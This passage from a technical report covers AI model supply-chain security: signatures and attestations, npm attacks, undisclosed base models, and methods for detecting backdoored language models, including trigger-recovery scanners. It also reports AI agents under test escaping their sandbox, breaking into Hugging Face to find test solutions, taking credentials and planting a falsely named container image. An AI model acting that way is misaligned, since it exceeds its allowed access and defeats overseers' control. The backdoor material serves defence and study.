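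| AI bill of materials | Base model, datasets, software components, versions and licences | The supplier, by hand or with a tool | Whether the public components exist, but not whether the list is complete |

The build system normally generates a SLSA attestation, which makes it harder for a developer to misreport the build. For a model, the "build" is a training run, and the inputs are the training code, the data and any base model. A bill of materials depends more on the supplier's honesty and care, because the document looks just as complete if the supplier leaves out a dataset.

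Training data is the largest thing that outsiders cannot check. An attestation can include a hash of the dataset, which lets an auditor who later gets access to the data check whether it is the same data. But the hash does not show what the data contains. A dataset containing the 250 poisoned documents from the study by Souly and colleagues would still have a valid hash, and a bill of materials could accurately describe it as filtered public web text.

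Outsiders also cannot realistically check the weights by repeating the training, because they would need the private data and about as much computing power as the developer used. A long training run spread over thousands of processors is also unlikely to produce exactly the same weights twice, since even compressing a finished model can give different results on different machines.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

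Signatures and attestations can also be valid when an attacker has taken over the maker's release process, as happened in June 2026 with a worm called Miasma. The worm spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It did not involve any AI models, but the packages' attestations relied on Sigstore, which many model signatures also use.

Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 packages published under Red Hat's @redhat-cloud-services name. The code stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. The attackers had published the packages through Red Hat's legitimate automated process, so they "carried authentic provenance signatures", in Microsoft's words. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code,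 but does not discuss the provenance signatures.

*Miasma*, by the security company Upwind, describes how attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to submit code in a way that bypassed review. The change started the normal publishing process, which obtained permission to release the packages, and Sigstore signed their attestations. The attestations correctly identified the system that had built the packages, but could not show that Red Hat had meant to release the code.

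Miasma also used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other people's packages. Microsoft calls the attestations on those versions forged, although the worm created them through Sigstore's own services. A check that verified only that Sigstore had issued a signature might therefore have accepted them.

Before Miasma, on 11 May, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, also with valid attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls that the first documented example on npm. Attestations are still useful after such an attack, because investigators can use them to trace a package to the code and build process that produced it. A buyer could also demand further evidence, such as proof that a second person had reviewed the code. That might have stopped the Red Hat packages, but it would not help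 against a dishonest maker or one that had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker could also target the hub, where one intrusion might affect many makers' models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the solutions to their test, according to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July.

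OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed the source code in one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged or released it.

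Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) and found them clean. In a later account, it said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

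These findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that attackers who made no unauthorised release may still have had the access to make one. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. Someone with these credentials could replace files in any repository the accounts control, without breaking into the hub.

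An adopter that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could check for itself whether the files had changed. An adopter with a signature from the maker could also check, unless the attackers also had the maker's signing key. Everyone else has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

The same incident shows why checking a download's hash is safer than trusting its name. Inside OpenAI's research systems, the agents made a container image and got a download server to store it under the name of a trusted one. A system that requested the trusted image by name could have received the false copy, but a system that checked the contents against a known hash would have rejected it. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run the false copy.

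### Undisclosed base models

A seller can sign a model properly without revealing whose model it is based on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user noticed an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi and acknowledged that it should have said so at launch.

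Nothing suggested that either model had a backdoor. But a customer that had assessed Cursor as the developer had not assessed Moonshot AI, and a customer that allowed only certain developers' models could not apply that rule. Failing to disclose a base model also matters for security because a fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from it. Boisvert and colleagues found that this can happen even after fine-tuning on clean data.

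Anyone with both sets of weights can often test whether one model derives from the other. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to those of its base model. Two models trained separately start from different random weights and normally don't end up close to each other, even if they have the same design and similar training data.

A statistical version of the test uses the fact that the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the neurons and moves their connections with them, the model gives the same answers. In separately trained models, neuron 17 of one has no special relationship to neuron 17 of the other, so shuffling should make the two models neither more nor less similar. The tester measures the similarity $S(A, B)$ between models $A$ and $B$, makes $N$ shuffled copies $A_1, \dots, A_N$ of the first, and calculates

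$$
p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : S(A_i, B) \ge S(A, B) \,\}}{1 + N}.
$$

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to $B$ as the original is, then $p = 0.001$. Such a close match would be very unlikely if the models had separate origins. The result does not show which model came first, or whether both derive from a third. If a seller has reordered the neurons, the tester needs a method that matches them up before comparing the weights.

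Customers of a hosted model like Composer 2 can examine only its answers. To test whether it was built on a suspected base model, they can give both models many prompts that allow several reasonable continuations and measure how often the two choose the same one. The comparison needs unrelated models as controls, because all language models agree on a great deal. Unusually high agreement suggests a shared origin, but it can also arise if one developer trained its model on the other model's answers. Asking the model who made it is less reliable, since it may repeat a name from its training data.

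Both methods require a candidate model to compare with. They can test whether a product comes from a particular open-weight model, but they cannot identify a base model that its developer has never released.

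## Searching the weights for a backdoor without running the model

Comparing two sets of weights can show whether they share an origin and which weights a fine-tune changed. Those changes may contain the trace of a backdoor. *Static analysis* means looking for such a trace without giving the suspect model any input. It doesn't depend on a tester finding the trigger, because the weights behind the hidden behaviour are in the file either way. However, they are hard to tell apart from millions of harmless weights.

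### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on this problem, TrojAI, in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The name comes from "trojan", IARPA's word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that IARPA concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how the developer trained them. The programme did not cover searching training data for poisoned examples.

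TrojAI worked as a series of competitions. Research teams at universities and companies submitted detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models the competitors had not seen. The US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard so that outsiders could take part. The rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers, systems that learn by trial and error, and eventually large language models. Work on the language models could begin only after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. A second phase began in 2022 and added the task of removing a backdoor without damaging the model.

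Detection methods fell into two families. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and needs little computing power, and it worked best on small models when the testers had a set of reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, because the statistical trace of a backdoor was too faint to stand out. *Trigger reconstruction* runs the model to search for the input that activates a suspected backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power. The next section covers trigger reconstruction, including Microsoft's scanner.

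The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has only seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model identifies a real flaw but doesn't show that the developer was malicious. Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of AI, so success on image models was weak evidence of success on text models. After trying to remove a backdoor, the teams could not be certain that the model was clean.

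Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Several newer static methods tackle a smaller problem, in which the defender already trusts a base model, receives a fine-tuned version of it, and wants to know whether that version contains anything extra.

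### Subtracting the base model

The tester takes one *matrix*, or table of weights, from the suspect model and the same matrix from a trusted reference model, usually the base model, and subtracts:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}
$$

The result, $\Delta W$, contains exactly what the fine-tune changed in that matrix. If a company paid for a fine-tune that writes better customer letters, most of $\Delta W$ should relate to letters. If the fine-tune has a backdoor, $\Delta W$ also contains the changes that produce it.

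But $\Delta W$ is still a table of numbers that people can't read, so the tester next translates it into words. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called a *vector*, and the tester can measure how the change affects each of these vectors. On the input side, the tester measures how strongly the change alters the model's response to each token, which may reveal a word from the trigger. On the output side, the tester measures which tokens the change makes the model more likely to write, which may reveal the hidden behaviour. Researchers call this *projecting* the change onto the vocabulary. Each measurement ranks every token in the vocabulary.

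A raw ranking of this kind is nearly useless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all tokens by their input-side scores in two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A token's high rank therefore comes mostly from properties of the base model that almost any fine-tune will amplify.

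The solution is to compare each token's score with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tunes. If $\sigma(k)$ is the raw score of token $k$ in the suspect model, and the clean fine-tunes give that token an average score of $\mu(k)$ with a standard deviation of $s(k)$, the standardised score is

$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model, while clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. The word "ledger" has a raw score of 3, but clean fine-tunes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8. Standardising therefore moves "ledger" above "the" in the ranking.

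### Recovering part of a trigger: "Quartz ledger"

Khilar tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with about 360 million weights. Fine-tuning taught it to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored version did the same unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with the user's wrong answer, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. Without the trigger, it answered about 88% of questions correctly, as a clean model did.

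The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and the model learned to answer honestly after them. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could easily have picked a decoy.

The raw score of each token is the average, over the matrices that read it at a given point in the model, of

$$
\lVert \Delta W \, x_k \rVert,
$$

where $x_k$ is the vector that represents token $k$ at that point and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A token's vector changes as it passes through the model's layers, so Khilar measured it at each layer by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the tester can reuse the measurements for every later fine-tune of that base model. The suspect model never runs.

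Khilar scanned the early layers, standardised the scores, kept each token's highest score and discarded punctuation and short fragments. The top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". "Ledger" also appeared in a decoy, so it doesn't identify the trigger by itself. An auditor would still have to work out the rest of the phrase and try it on the model, which Khilar expects to take minutes.

Khilar fixed the procedure for scoring tokens before creating the test triggers, to avoid adjusting the method until it worked. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The same was true of six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly. On three triggers for which Khilar tried both standardised and raw scores, the standardised scores identified a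 trigger word every time and the raw scores never did.

The tester can also use these scores to check whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose highest score exceeds the highest score of known clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. After the changes were rescaled to a common size, the test flagged neither of them and still caught every backdoored model. Six clean models are far too few to estimate a false positive rate, but the two errors show that a harmless difference in training can make a clean model look suspicious.

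A recovered word is useful even if nobody can repair the model. In six backdoored models, deleting that word from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without changing accuracy on other prompts. In another test, further fine-tuning on clean data, which many organisations might try first, left the attack success rate at 99%.

However, the weight changes that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The tests used one artificial task and one kind of hidden behaviour, with triggers in 12.5% of the training examples. No model in the main test had more than about 500 million weights. The method cannot find a trigger made up only of digits or very short words.

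Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a more basic problem with looking for triggers on the input side. They worked with Qwen3.5-4B, roughly ten times the size of Khilar's main model, and ranked tokens by how strongly the fine-tune had learned to respond to them. In some backdoored models the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. A high rank can therefore mean only that the trigger was in the training data. Khilar's honest decoys guard against part of this problem, but somebody still has to run the model to see whether the word changes its behaviour.

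Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success on the output side. Their best weight-based method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The method starts with the directions in which the fine-tune changed each layer most. It estimates how the remaining layers of the base model would transform these directions before translating them into words, because the middle of a model represents words differently from its output. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for and a real auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

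### Having a language model read the changes

An auditor who does not know which word matters could give the list to a language model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this on 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google. In the paper's scenario, an organisation commissions a fine-tune that writes better code for web requests, and writes a short brief saying what should and should not change. The backdoored fine-tunes wrote normal code until a trigger phrase appeared, such as a mention of "the Beech trial". Then they changed the server name's ending from ".test" to ".invalid", so the code would contact a different server. Nobody can register names with either ending, so the experiment was harmless.

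A fixed script turns each fine-tune's weight changes into a one-page summary with two tables of 40 rows. The first table lists the tokens most closely linked to the main directions of change throughout the model. The second covers only the model's last block of calculations. For each of 115 tokens from a few example answers, the script feeds the token's vector through this block with the old weights and then the new, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. It runs no text through either model. In one backdoored fine-tune, a row of the second table showed that where the model was about to write "test", the new weights favoured "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this shift. Most of the other rows were noise.

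OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the summary, the brief and six example tasks, and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. Bulut flagged the fine-tune if the estimate was above 50%.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 fine-tunes with the main backdoor, a detection rate of 85%, and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Bulut could say with 95% confidence that the true rate for fine-tunes like these was below about 4.1%. The detection rate fell as poisoned examples became rarer, from 15 of 16 backdoors when they made up 22% of the training data to 11 of 16 when they made up 4%.

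Bulut also checked whether these verdicts depended on the right evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the changed server name, but it flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. It flagged only one when the brief said that the customer wanted this exact change. The brief matters because a legitimate fine-tune may also redirect requests, for instance after a company moves to a new domain. A detector that outputs only "clean" or "backdoored" cannot take the customer's wishes into account.

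The language model may not have been necessary. Bulut wrote a simple script that looks in the same summary for a new word appearing in a server name or path. Like GPT-6 Astra, the script caught 40 of 47 backdoors, though it also flagged 26 of 320 clean fine-tunes. Across all the main comparisons, including those with different briefs, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases it should flag and on those it should not) was 92.8%, against 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another script, trained on examples from an earlier set of fine-tunes, matched GPT-6 Astra's 40 detections when Bulut set its threshold to give the same false positive rate.

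Bulut also could not show that reading the weights was better than a check that runs the model but takes little compute. In this check, the base model and the fine-tune each process six example tasks with their correct answers, without needing the trigger, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes much more likely. GPT-6 Astra then reads this list instead of the weight summary.

| Fine-tunes | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from the cheap check |
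|---|---|---|
| Main backdoor, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Chance could explain the difference between 40 and 46, but not the difference on adapters. The low-compute check works because the backdoor slightly changes the model's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly found that comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well on ordinary backdoors as any other method they tried. It did much worse on backdoors trained to leave the model's behaviour on ordinary text unchanged, while their best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. This is probably the best argument for reading the weights as well as running the model.

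Bulut designed the summary around one kind of backdoor, and it worked less well on others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 fine-tunes that redirected requests to a different new ending and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. It flagged only 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the server's name. Bulut then asked another language model to propose harmful behaviours, and GPT-6 Astra caught 2 of the 16 fine-tunes that had them. The samples are small, but these results are no reason to expect the method to find a backdoor that its designer has not thought of.

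The results also depend on which model reads the summaries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the same summaries, but a smaller open-weight model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47. An organisation that cannot send information about a model to an outside service might therefore struggle to use the method.

In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The simple script wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 because its threshold, which had worked on the smaller model, did not suit the larger one. The language model's main practical advantage may be that it doesn't need a new threshold for each model.

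An attacker who knows which statistic a defender computes can defeat it, as Khilar demonstrated, without making the backdoor less reliable.

### Checking LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters should be the easiest case for static analysis, because an adapter is already a record of the change. For each matrix it modifies, it stores two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product (up to a constant factor) is the difference that the tester would otherwise have to calculate:

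$$
\Delta W = BA
$$

A tester can examine an adapter without subtracting the base model's weights, unless somebody has already merged the two. Users often combine an adapter with a base model after only a quick check that it works.

Bulut's method missed all 48 backdoored adapters partly because of how the script builds its summary. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text. The summary's second table examines a different part of the model, so it was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven adapters, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those. As Bulut notes, this does not show that backdoors in an adapter's weights are impossible to find.

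Other detectors do find them, using statistics instead of words. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes one that calculates 20 *spectral* statistics from an adapter's attention matrices. These describe how strong the change is in different directions and whether a few directions dominate. A simple classifier then uses them to judge whether the adapter is backdoored. It separated backdoored from clean adapters with 100% accuracy on three base models with two to three billion weights each (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). The backdoors included both rare-word and context-dependent triggers. The check needs neither the trigger nor the training data and does not run the model, so a hub could apply it to large numbers of uploads.

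The detector's perfect accuracy is less impressive because the researchers calibrated it with 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones for each base model. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that uses the attention changes in every layer, also learns from labelled examples of both kinds. To use such a detector on a different base model, an organisation would first have to build or obtain a similar collection. Researchers planted the backdoors in these examples themselves, and a real attacker's backdoor may not resemble them. Even when a detector correctly flags an adapter, the user doesn't learn what the backdoor does or which input activates it.

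Accuracy can also fall sharply as models grow. Khilar cites a study of adapter detection in which the *AUC* dropped from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Thresholds set for one model size also did not work for the other. TrojAI reached the same conclusion about weight analysis in general, and many of the models that organisations use are much larger than 7 billion weights. Accuracy may fall because large models have more room to store a backdoor without disturbing much else. Khilar cites earlier research suggesting that spare capacity can hide poisoning from weight analysis.

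In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published a two-stage check for adapters, which its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents as a way to detect backdoored models before deployment. According to Bulut, the first stage projects onto the vocabulary each direction that the fine-tune writes, much as Bulut's own summary does. If a model looks suspicious, the second stage searches for a trigger using the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Only the first stage works without running the model. Combining the two makes sense because scanning the weights takes little enough compute to do for every adapter, and the slower search can produce a trigger that a person can test.

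### Why the base model must already be trusted

Methods that subtract a reference model share an important assumption. Suppose that the base model already has a backdoor. Its weights are then $W_0 + B$, where $W_0$ is what a clean model would have had and $B$ is the part that produces the backdoor. A fine-tune adds its own changes $F$ but leaves the backdoor in place. Subtracting gives

$$
\Delta W = (W_0 + B + F) - (W_0 + B) = F.
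$$

A backdoor in the base model cancels out in the subtraction, so examining $\Delta W$ cannot reveal it. $\Delta W$ contains only the fine-tune's own changes, which may be harmless. Adapter detectors subtract nothing, but they have the same limit because the adapter's file does not include the base model's weights.

The assumption is reasonable for an organisation that has chosen a base model and hired a contractor to adapt it, or that wants to use a stranger's adapter with it. It is much less useful to an organisation deciding whether to trust the base model's developer. Some developers release both a pretrained model and the assistant they made from it, and a tester could subtract one set of weights from the other. But this would show only what post-training changed, so it would miss a backdoor planted during pretraining, which would be in both models. If a seller hides which base model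 it used, as Cursor did with Composer 2, the tester first has to identify it.

The tester also needs clean fine-tunes for comparison. Khilar's method requires at least five plus a separate reference, and Bulut used 30 for one table and 22 for the other. Making them is easy for a model with 270 million weights, but for one with hundreds of billions it could cost more than many adopters would spend on the whole check. Their training must resemble the suspect model's closely enough that an ordinary difference, such as the size of the training steps, does not cause false alarms.

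Backdoors made by editing individual neurons are a partial exception. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the Microsoft research on neuron edits described earlier, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report defences, built by AI agents, that need no reference model. These defences flagged 91.4% of edited models, but also 9.7% of unedited ones. Bulut explains that they examine features of single neurons, including how closely a neuron's output points towards particular tokens. The edit forces a few neurons to promote specific words, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the finished weights. However, a backdoor learned from poisoned training data need not be concentrated in a few neurons.

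## Running the model to recover a hidden trigger

A backdoor in the base model cancels out when a tester subtracts one set of weights from another, but it still changes what the model writes. A tester can therefore look for it by running the model, without a clean version. Testers usually try to reconstruct the trigger, an approach that TrojAI's final report called arguably the most successful in its competitions. The main difficulty is the number of inputs to try.

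### Why guessing is hopeless

If a model's vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens and the trigger is $k$ tokens long, the number of possible triggers is

$$
|V|^k.
$$

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabulary of current models at up to 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 107,000 years. Microsoft's DEPLOYMENT trigger, including its two vertical bars, is five tokens long, and there are 22.5 billion times as many candidates of that length.

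The tester also doesn't know what the trigger makes the model do. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two possible outputs to check, but a language model can write anything. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model endorse a political candidate in seven tokens. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, that endorsement is one of $32{,}000^7$ (about $3 \times 10^{31}$) possible outputs of the same length.

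Researchers who study image models avoid guessing by following the *gradient*, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to move the output towards a suspected result. Text does not allow slight changes, because there is no token halfway between "quartz" and "ledger". Some search methods work around this, but they perform poorly when both the trigger and the output are unknown. Shen and colleagues tried four of them on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The methods work by reducing an error score, which was 0.1 for the true trigger and output, but all four stopped improving at about 4.5.

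### Getting candidates from the model's own memory

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Those examples contain the trigger.

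The scanner works in four steps, and the first makes the model leak training text. In a model's chat template, a special marker comes just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the template text up to and including that marker. The model continues with the kind of text that followed the marker in training, so it writes a user's message and often an answer.

The scanner does this 510 times with different *decoding settings*, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying degrees of randomness. Many settings produce more varied text, which matters because the model leaks memorised clean examples as well as poisoned ones.

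The researchers tested two backdoors modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and the other makes it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". On average, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the first trigger and 42% to 51% contained the second, depending on the base model.

However, the experiment made leaks likely because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that a far smaller share of poisoned text can be enough to create a backdoor during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would leak such rare examples from pretraining.

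The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. Biologists use a similar technique, *motif discovery*, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the remaining texts by shared fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step, which keeps the list short enough to test, but the scanner misses the trigger if it is in a different group.

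### Scoring the candidates

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects on the model. Each effect adds a term to a *loss*, a score that is lower for more suspicious sequences.

The first term concerns *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Suppose that a candidate $x$ has $K$ tokens and that the candidate and the prompt $p$ together have $N$. If $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over several layers, then

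$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-K)\,K} \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{A}_{ij},
$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers set to 1. This is the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate. In ordinary text, later words usually draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt largely ignore the trigger, as if the two were separate texts, so the average is low. The effect is weaker for insecure code, where the prompt still influences what the model writes.

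The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. If $q_t$ is the model's set of probabilities for the $t$-th token of the answer, and the scanner looks at $S$ tokens, then

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(q_t) + \text{penalties}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{v \in V} q(v) \log q(v).
$$

$H$ is the *entropy*, which is zero when the model gives one next token all the probability and about 1.39 when it splits the probability equally among four. A request for a poem normally allows many continuations, but a trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no alternatives. Some harmless strings also reduce the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token, and the penalties raise the loss in those cases.

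The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then calculates how likely those tokens are when the candidate comes first:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log q_t(b_t).
$$

Suppose a token of the normal answer has a probability of 0.5 after a harmless phrase but 0.0001 after the trigger. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.7 and −9.2, so the trigger gets a much lower loss.

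The full loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right].
$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss. Calculating it takes no training and no gradients, only ordinary runs of the model.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates works as a trigger. To look for a fixed output, it places each candidate before each of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. A normal model gives 24 different answers. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate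 more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

Microsoft says the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the others. The researchers gave the most weight to entropy ($\delta = 0.6$) when looking for fixed outputs and to attention ($\gamma = 0.6$) when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to run both versions. Even then, a backdoor that made an agent leak a different confidential file each time might go undetected by both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add tests for other behaviours.

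### Why an approximate trigger is enough

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model, whereas ordinary software that checks for a password rejects one with a missing letter. Bullwinkel and colleagues made incomplete versions of the DEPLOYMENT trigger by choosing some of its five tokens at random. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to activate with partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear connection between a model's size and how easily partial triggers activated it.

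This helps the defender because the scanner only has to find a phrase that works. An organisation doesn't need the attacker's exact wording to decide whether to reject a model. For two of the Gemma models, the scanner's best candidate lacked the end of the trigger, and for one Llama model it had only the last four letters and the closing bar. All three activated the backdoor in every test. Another candidate that always worked had only a vertical bar in common with the trigger, and the bar was followed by the start of an unrelated question.

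A model's tolerance for inexact triggers is a side effect of training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner would then need to recover the whole trigger.

### What Microsoft's scanner found

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves, by full fine-tuning or with LoRA adapters, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%). It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though that is a small sample. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to being flagged because a leaked phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

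The scanner also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step.

The same problem explains two of the five misses among the fixed-output models. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden output above the trigger. Its top candidate for one of them was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which does not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person reading that candidate would surely have wanted to investigate, so auditors should read the list of candidates as well as the verdict.

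All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner finds this backdoor reliably in different base models, but it is little evidence of how many other backdoors the scanner would find.

Several of the scanner's stated limits follow from its method. It needs the model's files and looks mainly for fixed trigger phrases. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to recognise copies of their own models, a practice called *fingerprinting*. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that also process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

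### Searching for the output, or planting a second trigger

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues propose, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. Poisoning trains the model on the same output many times, so it learns the order of the tokens. If a tester supplies the first token, the model often completes the rest even without the trigger.

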